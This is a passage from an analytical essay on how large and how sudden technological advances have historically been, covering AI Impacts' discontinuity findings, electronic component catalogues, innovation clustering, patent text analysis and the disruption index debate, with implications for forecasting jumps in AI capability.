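| 1,000 | 3.2 | 133 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 621 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 13,400 |

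With an index of 0.7, the largest advance would account for at least 30 per cent of all progress on average, however long the field had existed. With an index of 3, it would account for about 1 per cent of progress among 1,000 advances and less than 0.01 per cent among a million.

The index α also affects how well the sizes of past advances predict the sizes of future ones. Suppose a field has produced 1,000 advances and will produce another 1,000 from the same distribution. The chance that the second thousand includes one more than ten times as large as the previous record is 1/(1 + 10^α). This is about 0.1 per cent for an index of 3, but about 17 per cent for an index of 0.7. People planning safeguards could reasonably ignore the first chance but not the second.

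### Large ideas or large markets

An invention's returns depend not only on the size of the idea but also on how many people want it, whether competitors can copy it, how well the company sells it and whether it arrives at the right moment. These factors multiply each other. Two equally ingenious drugs could differ ten-thousandfold in returns if one treats a disease that affects a thousand people and the other a disease that affects ten million. Returns would strongly support the case for a few decisive leaps only if they measured the size of ideas.

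The range that Scherer and Harhoff found is consistent with very different estimates of how much these other factors matter. Suppose that the logarithm of an idea's size has a variance of 1.3, as it does for citations, that everything else affecting returns is independent of size, and that returns are lognormal. If the top tenth earns 48 per cent of returns, the variance of log returns is about 1.5, and the size of ideas would account for roughly 86 per cent of it. If the top tenth earns 93 per cent, the variance is about 7.6, and size would account for only 17 per cent.

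Citations may also make ideas look more equal than they are. A paper normally lists each source only once in its references, whether it took a minor detail or its whole method from that source. Very successful ideas can even stop being cited. Traag's example is the Nash equilibrium, a game theory concept so familiar that authors can use the name without citing the original paper. Returns can miss large ideas too, because they include only what the owner earns. Researchers who publish a fundamental method without patenting it may earn nothing from it directly.

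How suddenly AI could become dangerous depends more on the effects of an advance than on how original it is. A modest idea that makes a system useful to a billion people could require new safeguards sooner than a profound one that few people can apply. Returns therefore seem the better guide, because they at least reflect what people can do with an invention. But they also reflect patents, prices and marketing, which have little to do with what a system can do. The index of 0.7 is therefore a reason to take very large advances seriously, but it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate for AI.

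Better data could separate the size of an idea from the effects of markets and luck. Researchers could choose several hundred inventions before anyone knew how they would turn out, then record how much each improved technical performance and how much it earned in different countries. If inventions with similar technical gains earned similar amounts, the heavy tail in returns would mostly reflect differences between the inventions themselves. If their earnings differed a thousandfold, or the same invention did well in one country and failed in another, markets and luck would better explain the tail.

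Hanson's other proposed test, which compares AI systems with different architectures, needs no data on money or citations. Researchers could extend it by removing one idea at a time from a modern system and measuring how much extra training compute the system needs to recover its performance. Doing this for a few hundred ideas, chosen regardless of how famous they are, would give the size distribution of advances in AI. Each idea would have to be tested at several scales, because some ideas' benefits grow with scale, as the transformer's did.

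## Whether large ideas cause sudden jumps in performance

The transformer was a large idea that raised performance gradually, and performance can also jump without a large idea. From about 2015 to 2019, researchers at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, hoping to learn how likely one is in AI. Grace summarised their findings in 2020, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, later updated) gives the detailed figures.

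### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers sized each discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracted the years that had passed since the previous record:

discontinuity = (new record − previous record) / earlier yearly gain − years since the previous record

The record temperature for superconductivity jumped in 1987. The best material known in 1986 lost its electrical resistance at 35 kelvin (K), or 35 degrees Celsius above absolute zero, and a new material reached 93 K the next year. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record had risen by an average of 0.41 K a year from 1911 to 1986. At that rate, the 58 K gain would have taken about 141 years instead of one, a discontinuity of 140 years.

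The researchers noted every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear and the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. Applying this label took judgement, but it kept them from drawing strong conclusions from sparse or noisy data.

The formula subtracts the years that have passed, so catching up after a stall doesn't count. Suppose a record normally rises by 2 units a year, stands still for a century and then rises by 200 units in a day. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* would score that rise as zero. People living through it would call it a jump, so the measure could miss some of the bursts that the mixed view predicts.

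### Ten large jumps

The investigation covered 37 trends by Grace's opening count and 38 in the final tables. Ten events caused large robust discontinuities.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
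| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
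| 1987 | Ceramic superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another five events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 events put some record at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, which was too unclear to make this remarkable. Grace thinks many details could be wrong, but she would be surprised if better data added or removed more than three of the large robust cases.

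Of the ten events, only nuclear weapons and the superconductor depended directly on recent discoveries in basic science. The telegraph cables, the flight and the missile used fairly new technologies to do what ships or planes already did. The pyramid, the ship, the gun and the bridge were mostly much larger versions of familiar things, although the bridge's designer relied on an unconfirmed theory that long decks could be thinner.

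### How common the jumps were

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust discontinuity, and just over half had a discontinuity of some kind. On average, large robust discontinuities made up 1.4 per cent of a trend's new data points but accounted for 14 per cent of its total progress, so each contributed about ten times as much as an average point. In the trends that had at least one, they accounted for 38 per cent of the progress.

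Large robust jumps were still rare, averaging about one per trend per thousand years. Somebody following 100 similar measures would expect to see one in a decade.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that were easy to find.

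This kind of selection can make large jumps look much more common than they are. If 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and people suggest 80 per cent of those and 9 per cent of the others, the researchers will receive 40 trends with jumps and about 86 without. They'll find a jump in about 32 per cent of the trends they study, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

AI Impacts therefore describes its rates as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods. Grace also came to think that jumps were more common than she had expected. Many early suggestions had turned out to be smooth, but the researchers later found discontinuities where they weren't looking for them.

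### An aeroplane

Alcock and Brown's 1919 transatlantic flight is the clearest case of gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Passenger liners had raised the Atlantic speed record from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots in a modified bomber. The extra 80 knots equaled about 361 years of progress at the liners' rate, and AI Impacts subtracts the decade since the previous record to get 351.

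The speed of aeroplanes did not jump in 1919. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one discontinuity of more than ten years' progress, in 1956. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, another plane had crossed the ocean in stages, but the journey took more than ten days, too long to beat the liners' record.

Powered flight was a large idea by almost any standard, but the Atlantic record did not jump until 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Anyone following the speed and range of aeroplanes would have had years of warning, which the Atlantic record alone did not provide.

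### A missile

The 1957 missile also had to cross a threshold, but its range depended on its speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that gives the greatest range, travels a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometres, which requires a launch speed of about 5,000 metres a second and gives a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots.

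A plane set the previous record of 288 knots in 1945. A missile with that horizontal speed would have landed after about four and a half kilometres. Missiles therefore couldn't overtake planes gradually in this contest, because any missile able to enter it would be more than twenty times as fast.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7 averaged about 10,000 knots, which would make the discontinuity about 500 years. The true speed is uncertain, but this hardly affects the conclusion. The discontinuity would be less than a century only if the missile's horizontal speed were below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres.

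Germany's V-2 rocket had reached an altitude of 175 kilometres by 1944, thirteen years before the R-7 flew, which supports Grace's view that the jump was foreseeable. She shows in hindsight that the trends contained enough information for a forecast, but she doesn't report whether anyone used them to make one.

### A ceramic

Physicists had much less warning with superconductors. They had a successful theory of superconductivity from 1957, and they understood it to rule out superconductors much above 30 K. The slow rise in the record temperature seemed to support this limit. Most earlier record holders had been metal alloys, but in 1986 researchers found that a ceramic containing copper and oxygen could superconduct at 35 K.

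This discovery was the conceptual advance and won a Nobel Prize, but it put the record only 26 years ahead of trend. Grace doesn't count that lead as robust because the earlier trend was uneven. The large jump came the following year, when researchers tried a related ceramic and reached 93 K.

So the large idea came only about a year before the large jump. An observer in 1986 could have noticed that the supposed limit no longer held and that nobody had explored the new class of materials. She could not have predicted from the old trend or the theory how far the record was about to rise. If a new approach to AI behaved like this, the useful warning would be a modest result that was impossible under existing theory.

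### Straight lines and curves

All three figures assume that the earlier records would have continued along a straight line. AI Impacts generally used an exponential curve if a trend curved upwards and a straight line if it didn't. The table shows roughly how large the three jumps would be if the earlier records had instead grown by a constant percentage each year.

| Event | Straight line | Exponential curve |
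|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 years | 100 years |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 years | 28 years |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | 140 years | 34 years |

The discontinuities for the missile and the superconductor would no longer count as large. The size of the *Great Eastern*'s discontinuity depends even more on the choice of curve. It was about 400 years on an exponential trend, but 11 or 13 years on a steeper curve that better fits the size of British warships.

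A straight line describes the liners reasonably well. AI forecasters more often assume exponential growth, so the right-hand column may better show what a comparable surprise in AI would look like. Even 28 years of progress at once would overwhelm most plans, so the choice of curve affects the count of large jumps more than it affects whether these three were surprising.

### Features and overall performance

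Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. AI Impacts separated measures of a single desirable feature, such as a ship's size, from measures close to the purpose of the work, such as how much cotton a person can clean in a day. It also separated measures of products from technical measures, such as the energy of a particle accelerator.

| Type of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend |
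|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Overall product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

These counts include the uncertain cases. More than half of the discontinuities in product features came from ships and tall structures, and several of those trends overlap. For example, the Empire State Building counts four times because it appears in four measures of height. The true gap between features and overall performance could therefore be smaller. Six trends are also too few to show that overall performance never makes a large jump.

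There is good reason to expect some gap, though, because people can often improve one feature quickly if they are willing to spend more or give up something else. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun had a range of 75 miles, but at that distance it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that a gun with this range may have been possible for some time before anybody thought it worth building.

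The first transatlantic telegraph was far more useful, but its advantage also depended on the measure. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took more than a week to carry a message. This was a 2,085-year jump in speed for short messages, but a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

The researchers found no discontinuities in the three measures that took costs into account. This fits AI Impacts' theoretical argument that value for money should jump less often than a single feature. But the data for these measures were especially poor, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

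A jump in one capability could matter for safety even if a model's overall value rises smoothly. A model that suddenly became much better at finding security flaws could be used in dangerous attacks before it was cheap or reliable enough for ordinary use, even if sales and average test scores were growing smoothly.

### Faster progress after a jump

Discontinuities often marked the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. Since 20 of the 38 trends had a discontinuity, we would expect only about eight of the 15 to have one if the two were unrelated, and the dates would rarely match.

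Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link comes from the method, because the researchers usually waited for a third data point before accepting that a faster trend had begun. Until then, they measured new records against the old, slower trend, which made them more likely to find a discontinuity.

The changes in the rate of progress were often large. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles an hour each year before the 1956 jump and by 129 afterwards. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about half a per cent a year before a jump in 1943, which Grace doesn't count as robust, and by an average of 90 per cent a year for the next 65 years, mainly because of lasers.

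Superconductors show how wrong a forecast could be if it treats a jump as a single event. Someone who saw the 93 K record in 1987 and assumed progress would return to the old rate of 0.41 K a year would have expected to wait about 90 years for 130 K, but researchers passed it in six.

But the faster rate may not last. AI Impacts puts the later rate for superconductors at 5.7 K a year, but that average runs to 2015 and includes a material that works only under enormous pressure. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the record at ordinary pressure, about 133 K, stood for more than 30 years. The history at ordinary pressure looks more like a jump, followed by a few years of rapid refinement and then a long stall. Building height also stalled after a century of ever larger pyramids, and nobody built anything taller for nearly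 four thousand years.

### Jumps in electronic components

AI Impacts had only a few dozen trends, many with sparse data, whereas M'Hamdi and Jeong had about 1.74 million records of electronic components from the catalogues of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. For their main analysis, they picked 29 capabilities by hand, such as the clock speed of memory chips.

For each capability, they took the level that only the best 1 per cent of a year's products reached, and defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted an improvement in the frontier of more than about 26 per cent between one usable year and the next as a substantial advance, and a run of advances in consecutive years as one episode.

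Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8 per cent) lasted a single year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked at 73 three-year windows that began with a substantial advance. On average, the first year accounted for 79.3 per cent of the three-year improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The share of single-year episodes is weaker evidence of jumps than it seems. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11 per cent. If advances were equally common among the original 29 capabilities and arrived independently of each other, each would have an 89 per cent chance of being followed by a year without one. In that case 89 per cent of episodes would last a single year, which is more than actually did.

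The definition also hides steady progress. A component that improved by 20 per cent every year would become ten times better in about 13 years without a single substantial advance. Missing data can instead make steady progress look sudden. If a capability improves by 10 per cent a year and two years are missing from the catalogues, three years of growth will appear as one advance of 33 per cent.

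Another problem is that M'Hamdi and Jeong counted only three-year windows that began with a large gain. This is like choosing students who did unusually well on their first test and finding that they scored lower on later ones. The table shows the effect of this selection on three imaginary capabilities.

| Yearly gains | First year's share in all windows with a gain | First year's share in windows that begin with an advance |
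|---|---|---|
| The same large gain every year | 33% | 33% |
| Random gains, more than twice the average in one year out of seven | 33% | 63% |
| An 11% chance of a fixed gain each year, otherwise none | 33% | 89% |

In the second row, gains follow an exponential distribution, and only those above twice the average count as advances. Progress is uneven but never stops, and each year's gain is independent of the next. Choosing windows that begin with an advance nearly doubles the first year's share.

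The observed 79.3 per cent falls between the last two rows. It seems to rule out perfectly even progress, but it could come from rare independent steps, or from moderately uneven progress that looks more abrupt because of missing years. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they would need to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare events to establish what produced the pattern. They also say that this figure doesn't measure how much of a component's whole history came from its few largest advances.

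M'Hamdi and Jeong then tested whether the market gave any warning of an advance. They trained one model on four facts about each capability's past, such as its recent improvement and the time since its last advance. They trained a second model on the same four facts plus twenty about the market, such as how many manufacturers were competing near the frontier and how quickly the typical product was improving. They tested how well both models predicted advances in years later than any in the training data.

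The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. The researchers scored each model by how likely it was to rank a year with an advance above a year without one, and this probability fell by about four percentage points on average. The second model was also overconfident. When it gave a 30 to 40 per cent chance of an advance, one followed only 10 per cent of the time.

This is discouraging for anybody who hopes to predict jumps by watching products on sale. But the catalogues contained no prices, sales figures or laboratory results, and some years had very few advances to predict. An engineer at one of the manufacturers would probably have known about a new component long before it reached a catalogue. People at AI companies likely have the same advantage, since they can test a model before outsiders see it.

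The study provides little evidence on whether large ideas cause jumps, because M'Hamdi and Jeong didn't identify what caused each advance. A 26 per cent gain could come from a new principle, a better factory or a manufacturer's decision to sell a more expensive part.

### How often a large idea produces a jump

Most of the famous inventions that AI Impacts checked did not cause a robust jump. Book production rose greatly after the printing press, but the data came at intervals of 50 or 100 years and showed similar rises in nearby centuries. The change in growth rate was clearer, with the doubling time of book production falling from 104 years to 43. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, though the data are poor, and two obscure earlier gins appear to have made larger jumps. Breech-loading rifles fired no faster than some other guns of their time. Neither penicillin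 nor the image-recognition network AlexNet caused a discontinuity of more than ten years in the measures that AI Impacts tried.

Grace also looked at a list of about 70 major scientific discoveries of the twentieth century. Two discoveries of that rank, nuclear fission and ceramic superconductors, led to large robust jumps in her data. That is about 3 per cent, which is a minimum because nobody checked most of the others for jumps. Many, such as discoveries about distant stars, gave people no new ability that could be measured.

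The evidence therefore suggests that a large idea usually raises performance gradually or speeds up later progress, and only occasionally causes a clear jump in a measure that people already follow. How often this happens is still unknown. The 32 per cent figure is a share of trends, not of large ideas, and the researchers chose those trends because they expected jumps.

A better study would begin with the ideas, by drawing a random sample of advances that specialists considered important at the time. Researchers would choose one measure of overall performance for each advance before looking at the data, then compare how often jumps followed the advances and how often they followed random dates in the same records. If jumps followed 10 per cent of the advances and 1 per cent of the random dates, the researchers could conclude that large ideas sometimes cause jumps but usually do not. If the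 rates were equal, the jumps would probably have other causes, such as a sudden rise in spending. The study would need to follow each idea for at least twenty years to avoid missing cases like the aeroplane.

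## When breakthroughs arrive

Anyone forecasting the next large advance has to assume something about how they are spaced. If large advances come at random, another is as likely next year after a quiet decade as after a busy one. If they come in regular waves, people can prepare for the next wave. If they are becoming rarer, the chance of seeing one shrinks every year.

### Random arrivals

The usual benchmark is a Poisson process, in which the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, no matter how recently the last one came. In a field that averages three breakthroughs a decade, the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − *e*^−0.3, or about 26 per cent.

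Breakthroughs that arrive at random are less evenly spaced than most people expect. At an average of three a decade, 5 per cent of decades would have no breakthroughs and 8 per cent would have six or more. A century would have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one empty decade and a 58 per cent chance of including at least one with six or more. A historian could easily mistake an empty decade for a period of stagnation and a crowded one for a golden age.

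Counts from a Poisson process have a variance equal to their mean, which gives a simple test for clustering. The table shows three imaginary fields with 30 breakthroughs each.

| Pattern | Breakthroughs in each of ten decades | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 3, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Random | 2, 5, 3, 0, 4, 5, 2, 3, 1, 5 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Clustered | 0, 1, 9, 8, 0, 1, 0, 9, 2, 0 | 3 | 15.8 |

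The variance is the sum of the squared differences between each decade's count and the mean, divided by nine, which is one less than the number of decades. In the random field the squared differences add up to 28, so the variance is 3.1. Overdispersion is the statistical term for a variance well above the mean.

A rising trend can also cause overdispersion. If a field averaged one breakthrough a decade for fifty years and then five a decade for the next fifty, the variance over the whole century would be about 7, even though arrivals were random throughout. Researchers therefore have to remove the trend before testing for clustering. The variance also doesn't depend on the order of the decades. Shuffling the clustered row would leave it at 15.8, so researchers need separate tests to find regular waves or busy periods that tend to continue.

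Scott Alexander's rule of thumb is that the longer the wait since the transformer, the less likely an equally large advance is in the next few years. This can hold even if advances arrive at random, so that the wait itself has no effect on when the next one comes. Nobody knows the true rate, and nine years without another such advance are evidence that it is low.

### Basic innovations and long waves

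In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff described waves in prices and output that lasted about half a century. Later writers tried to explain these waves by clusters of "basic" innovations, those large enough to create new industries. Gerhard Mensch argued in 1975 that the clusters come during depressions, because companies turn to radical ideas only when profits from existing technology fall. If he was right, forecasters could expect a cluster roughly every fifty years.

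In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) tested whether basic innovations cluster in time. They merged two earlier lists, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagreed. The merged series runs from 1764 to 1976 and has zero to eight innovations a year.

Some earlier researchers used tests designed for normally distributed data and divided history into periods according to the supposed dates of the long waves. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, objects that dividing history this way can pick out periods that were busy or quiet by chance. He and Verspagen used Poisson regression, which fits a smooth trend to the expected number of innovations and assumes that the counts vary randomly around it. They compared this with a negative binomial model, in which the underlying rate also varies randomly, so the variance of the counts exceeds their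 mean.

The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, so the innovations were more clustered than a Poisson process would typically produce. But the clusters had no regular period, and a busy spell did not make further innovations more likely. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that writers who attributed long waves to clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

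Clusters of this kind make forecasts less certain and don't help predict when the next breakthrough will come. Suppose a field averages three breakthroughs a decade with a variance of 6. The chance of a decade with no breakthroughs is 12.5 per cent under the negative binomial model, compared with 5 per cent under a Poisson model, and the chance of seven or more is 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent, so planners would need to allow for both.

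The trend has a larger effect on the yearly chance of an innovation. In *Cycles in basic innovations*, De Groot and Franses (2005) fitted the same series with a model in which the expected number of innovations grew by about 1 per cent a year. Leaving aside the model's cycles, that number rises from 0.3 in 1764 to 2.8 in 1976, so the chance of at least one innovation in a year rises from 26 to 94 per cent. These figures cover all technology, so the rate for a single field such as AI would be far lower.

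De Groot and Franses also found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years, which seems to contradict Silverberg and Verspagen. But they chose these lengths by trying 66 and keeping those that fitted best. In data with no cycles, about three of 66 lengths would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck. The 13-year and 34-year cycles failed that test even after this selection. Their model also assumed that the variance equalled the mean once the trend and cycles were removed, so random clusters could appear as cycles.

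The 61-year cycle has the strongest statistical support, but the 213 years of data contain only three and a half repetitions of it. The relationship between the combined cycles and the economy also changed. Before 1850, low points in Kondratieff's wave coincided with low points in innovation, but after 1883 they coincided with peaks in innovation. De Groot and Franses say they can't tell which pattern will continue. It would therefore be unwise to time any preparations by these cycles.

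### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

Lists of basic innovations depend on somebody's judgement of what was important. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) instead used a computer to compare the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010, looking for those that differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones.

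They first gave each word in a patent a weight, which is higher if the patent uses the word often and few earlier patents used it. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor shows why only earlier patents should count. It was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". A standard method, which counts all patents, would give the phrase little weight because it later became common. Kelly and colleagues gave it a high weight because it was rare in 1888.

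They then scored the similarity of each pair of patents from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. A patent's importance is a ratio:

importance = total similarity to patents filed in the next ten years / total similarity to patents filed in the previous five

Suppose a patent has a total similarity of 50 to earlier patents and 300 to later ones. Its score is 300 divided by 50, or 6. A patent in a crowded field might have totals of 400 and 800. Its total similarity to later patents is higher than the first patent's, but it scores only 2 because its similarity to earlier patents is also higher.

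Kelly and colleagues subtracted the average score for each year, to allow for changes in language, and called the top 10 per cent of all patents breakthroughs. The number of breakthroughs per person in the United States was high in three periods. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone, electric lighting and improvements to railways. Chemicals, especially plastics, stood out in the second, from 1920 to 1935. The third, led by computing, genetics and telecommunications, began in 1985 and was still under way when the data ended.

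These waves are much longer than random year-to-year variation would produce, which seems at odds with Silverberg and Verspagen's finding that busy spells did not persist. The two studies probably differ because they counted different things. Counting a tenth of nine million patents as breakthroughs gives about 900,000, so one basic innovation can account for many of them. Kelly and colleagues list 13 patents for the telephone, most of them in the top 1 per cent. A few large ideas could arrive at random and each still produce a long wave of related patents. In that case, a wave makes further advances in the same technology more likely but is little help in predicting when the next unrelated one will come.

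The latest wave may also look larger than it was. Patenting per person rose sharply after 1980, so breakthroughs per person would have risen even if the share of patents that counted as breakthroughs had stayed the same. Kelly and colleagues also warn that when inventors in a field start patenting more, as happened with software, earlier patents in that field can look more influential than they were.

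Still, the index seems to measure something that matters to the economy. When it was one standard deviation higher, annual productivity growth was 0.5 to 2 per cent higher over the next ten years. Industries with more breakthroughs also had faster productivity growth over the next five. This doesn't show that the breakthroughs caused the growth, since more spending on research and equipment could raise both. Silverberg and Lehnert found a longer delay. Their measure of innovation was almost uncorrelated with productivity growth at the time but was a good predictor of growth 20 to 30 years later.

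### The disruption index

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive", meaning less likely to replace the work they built on. Many people took this as evidence that breakthroughs are becoming rarer.

Their measure, the CD index, looks at which later papers cite a paper and which cite its references, usually over the first five years. It sorts the later papers into three groups. *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The index is then:

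CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

It runs from −1, when every later paper cites both the original and its references, to 1, when later papers cite the original but none of its references. The table shows three examples.

| Paper | *F* | *B* | *R* | CD index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces earlier work | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Builds on earlier work | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| The second paper, with its references missing from the database | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

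In the third row, the paper is the same, but the database has lost the paper's reference list. No other paper can then appear to cite those references, so a paper that built on earlier work gets the highest possible score.

Park, Leahey and Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the average index fell by 79 to 100 per cent, depending on the field. Even if these figures are accurate, they do not measure the size of ideas. A paper without references scores 1 whether it receives one citation or ten thousand, and a major advance can score low if later authors always cite it together with the work it extended.

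### Missing references

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argue that missing references caused much of the decline. They found that 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents in the 2023 data had a score of exactly 1. A software bug had left these out of the 2023 paper's charts of score distributions, but they still counted towards the averages. Removing them made the decline almost disappear for papers and shrink substantially for patents.

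About 4.3 per cent of the 22.5 million papers in the analysis had a perfect score of 1, which would add 0.043 to the average. The average score was 0.040, so these papers account for roughly all of it. If their share fell over time, the average would fall steeply even if no other paper's score changed.

Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had no recorded references. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. These missing records were more common among older works, so the average score fell as record-keeping improved.

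In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply that the 100 papers came from one database, SciSciNet, whereas their study mainly used another, Web of Science. Of the 48 papers that appear in both, Web of Science had correctly recorded the references of 45. The other three were not in the 2023 study because they were not English-language research articles. Park and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the SciSciNet works they could check were not research. Editorials and obituaries were common, and SciSciNet also included 456 *For Dummies* guides.

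This answers the hand check well but doesn't explain the 972,161 perfect scores in Web of Science. Park and colleagues argue that some important papers really have no references because they opened new fields. Checking a random sample of the perfect-scoring papers against the originals would show how many really have none.

Park and colleagues also reran the analysis with the statistical model that Holst and colleagues designed to correct for works without references. The predicted score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Park and colleagues compare the fall for papers to the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. An increase of that size would also move a median paper to the 93rd percentile, because most scores are bunched closely together. The size of the fall matters more than its statistical significance,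 because with so many papers even a tiny decline would be significant.

Longer reference lists could explain some of the remaining decline. Suppose each reference in a later paper has a 1 per cent chance of matching one of the original paper's references. A later paper with 20 other references has an 18 per cent chance of at least one match, and one with 40 has a 33 per cent chance. With longer lists, more papers citing the original would fall into group *B*, and its score would drop even though its idea was no smaller. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) makes a similar argument. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, that paper's corrected figures suggest that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. In *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023)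 restored missing patent citations and found disruption increasing in several technology fields.

Park and colleagues tried to rule out such effects by comparing the real citations with randomly shuffled ones that kept each paper's number of references and citations. Holst and colleagues had found that the average index fell in the shuffled data too. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling largely preserves *R*, so the index should follow a similar curve in both datasets. When they used a version of the index without *R*, it fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data. They also cite nearly 100 other studies that found a decline, some of which didn't use citations. Many of the rest use similar data or the same index, so they are not 100 independent tests.

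*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led their research, told his university, VUB in Brussels, that the correction does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. In October, Curry (2026) described the dispute in *Meta Morsels 3* as not yet fully resolved. The evidence so far seems to support some decline in the average index, but not the near-total collapse first reported.

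### A smaller share of more research

Large advances can remain as frequent as before even if average disruptiveness has really fallen. Park's university, INSEAD, describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature, and Huxiu reports that the number of highly disruptive works has stayed roughly constant for decades. If 100 of 10,000 papers are highly disruptive in one year, and 100 of a million are in a later year, the share has fallen by 99 per cent but the number per year is the same.

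Each researcher's chance of making a breakthrough can fall while the field's yearly chance stays the same. Ritter (2026) points out in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that US productivity growth is lower than in the 1950s and 1960s even though research has expanded. Many economists think new discoveries have become harder to make. Huxiu gives the example of computer chips, where maintaining the historical rate of improvement now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If a field needs 18 times as many people as before to produce three breakthroughs a decade, each person's chance has fallen 18-fold, but the field's chance of a breakthrough in a given year is still 26 per cent. That yearly chance would fall if the number of researchers stopped growing while discoveries kept getting harder, and would rise if AI systems increased the amount of research faster than the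 difficulty grew.

An average across all of science may also be a poor guide to AI. Park and colleagues note that several studies found disruptiveness increasing in young or fast-changing fields, including AI.

### Lists made in hindsight

Every count of breakthroughs depends on when and how someone chose what to include. Experts chose most of the innovations on the lists that Silverberg and Verspagen used, and the dates are often disputed. Critics of Mensch complained that the case studies he relied on were never meant to be representative and dealt more with inventions than with their first commercial use. Since the two can be years apart, the choice of date can move an innovation into or out of a supposed cluster.

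Compilers also have to decide what counts as one innovation. Generators, electric lights and alternating-current motors could count as three innovations or as parts of a single electrical system. Counting them separately would produce a cluster in the late nineteenth century that could disappear if they were combined. Some of the overdispersion that Silverberg and Verspagen found may therefore come from how the lists divide related work.

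Text analysis avoids some of these judgements, but Kelly and colleagues still used online lists of about 250 famous patents to check their scores. After adjustment for differences between years, the famous patents ranked on average above 78 per cent of all patents by text score and above 75 per cent by citations. The text scores put pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. The method probably misses some important inventions, and fame is probably also an unreliable test of what a patent contributed.

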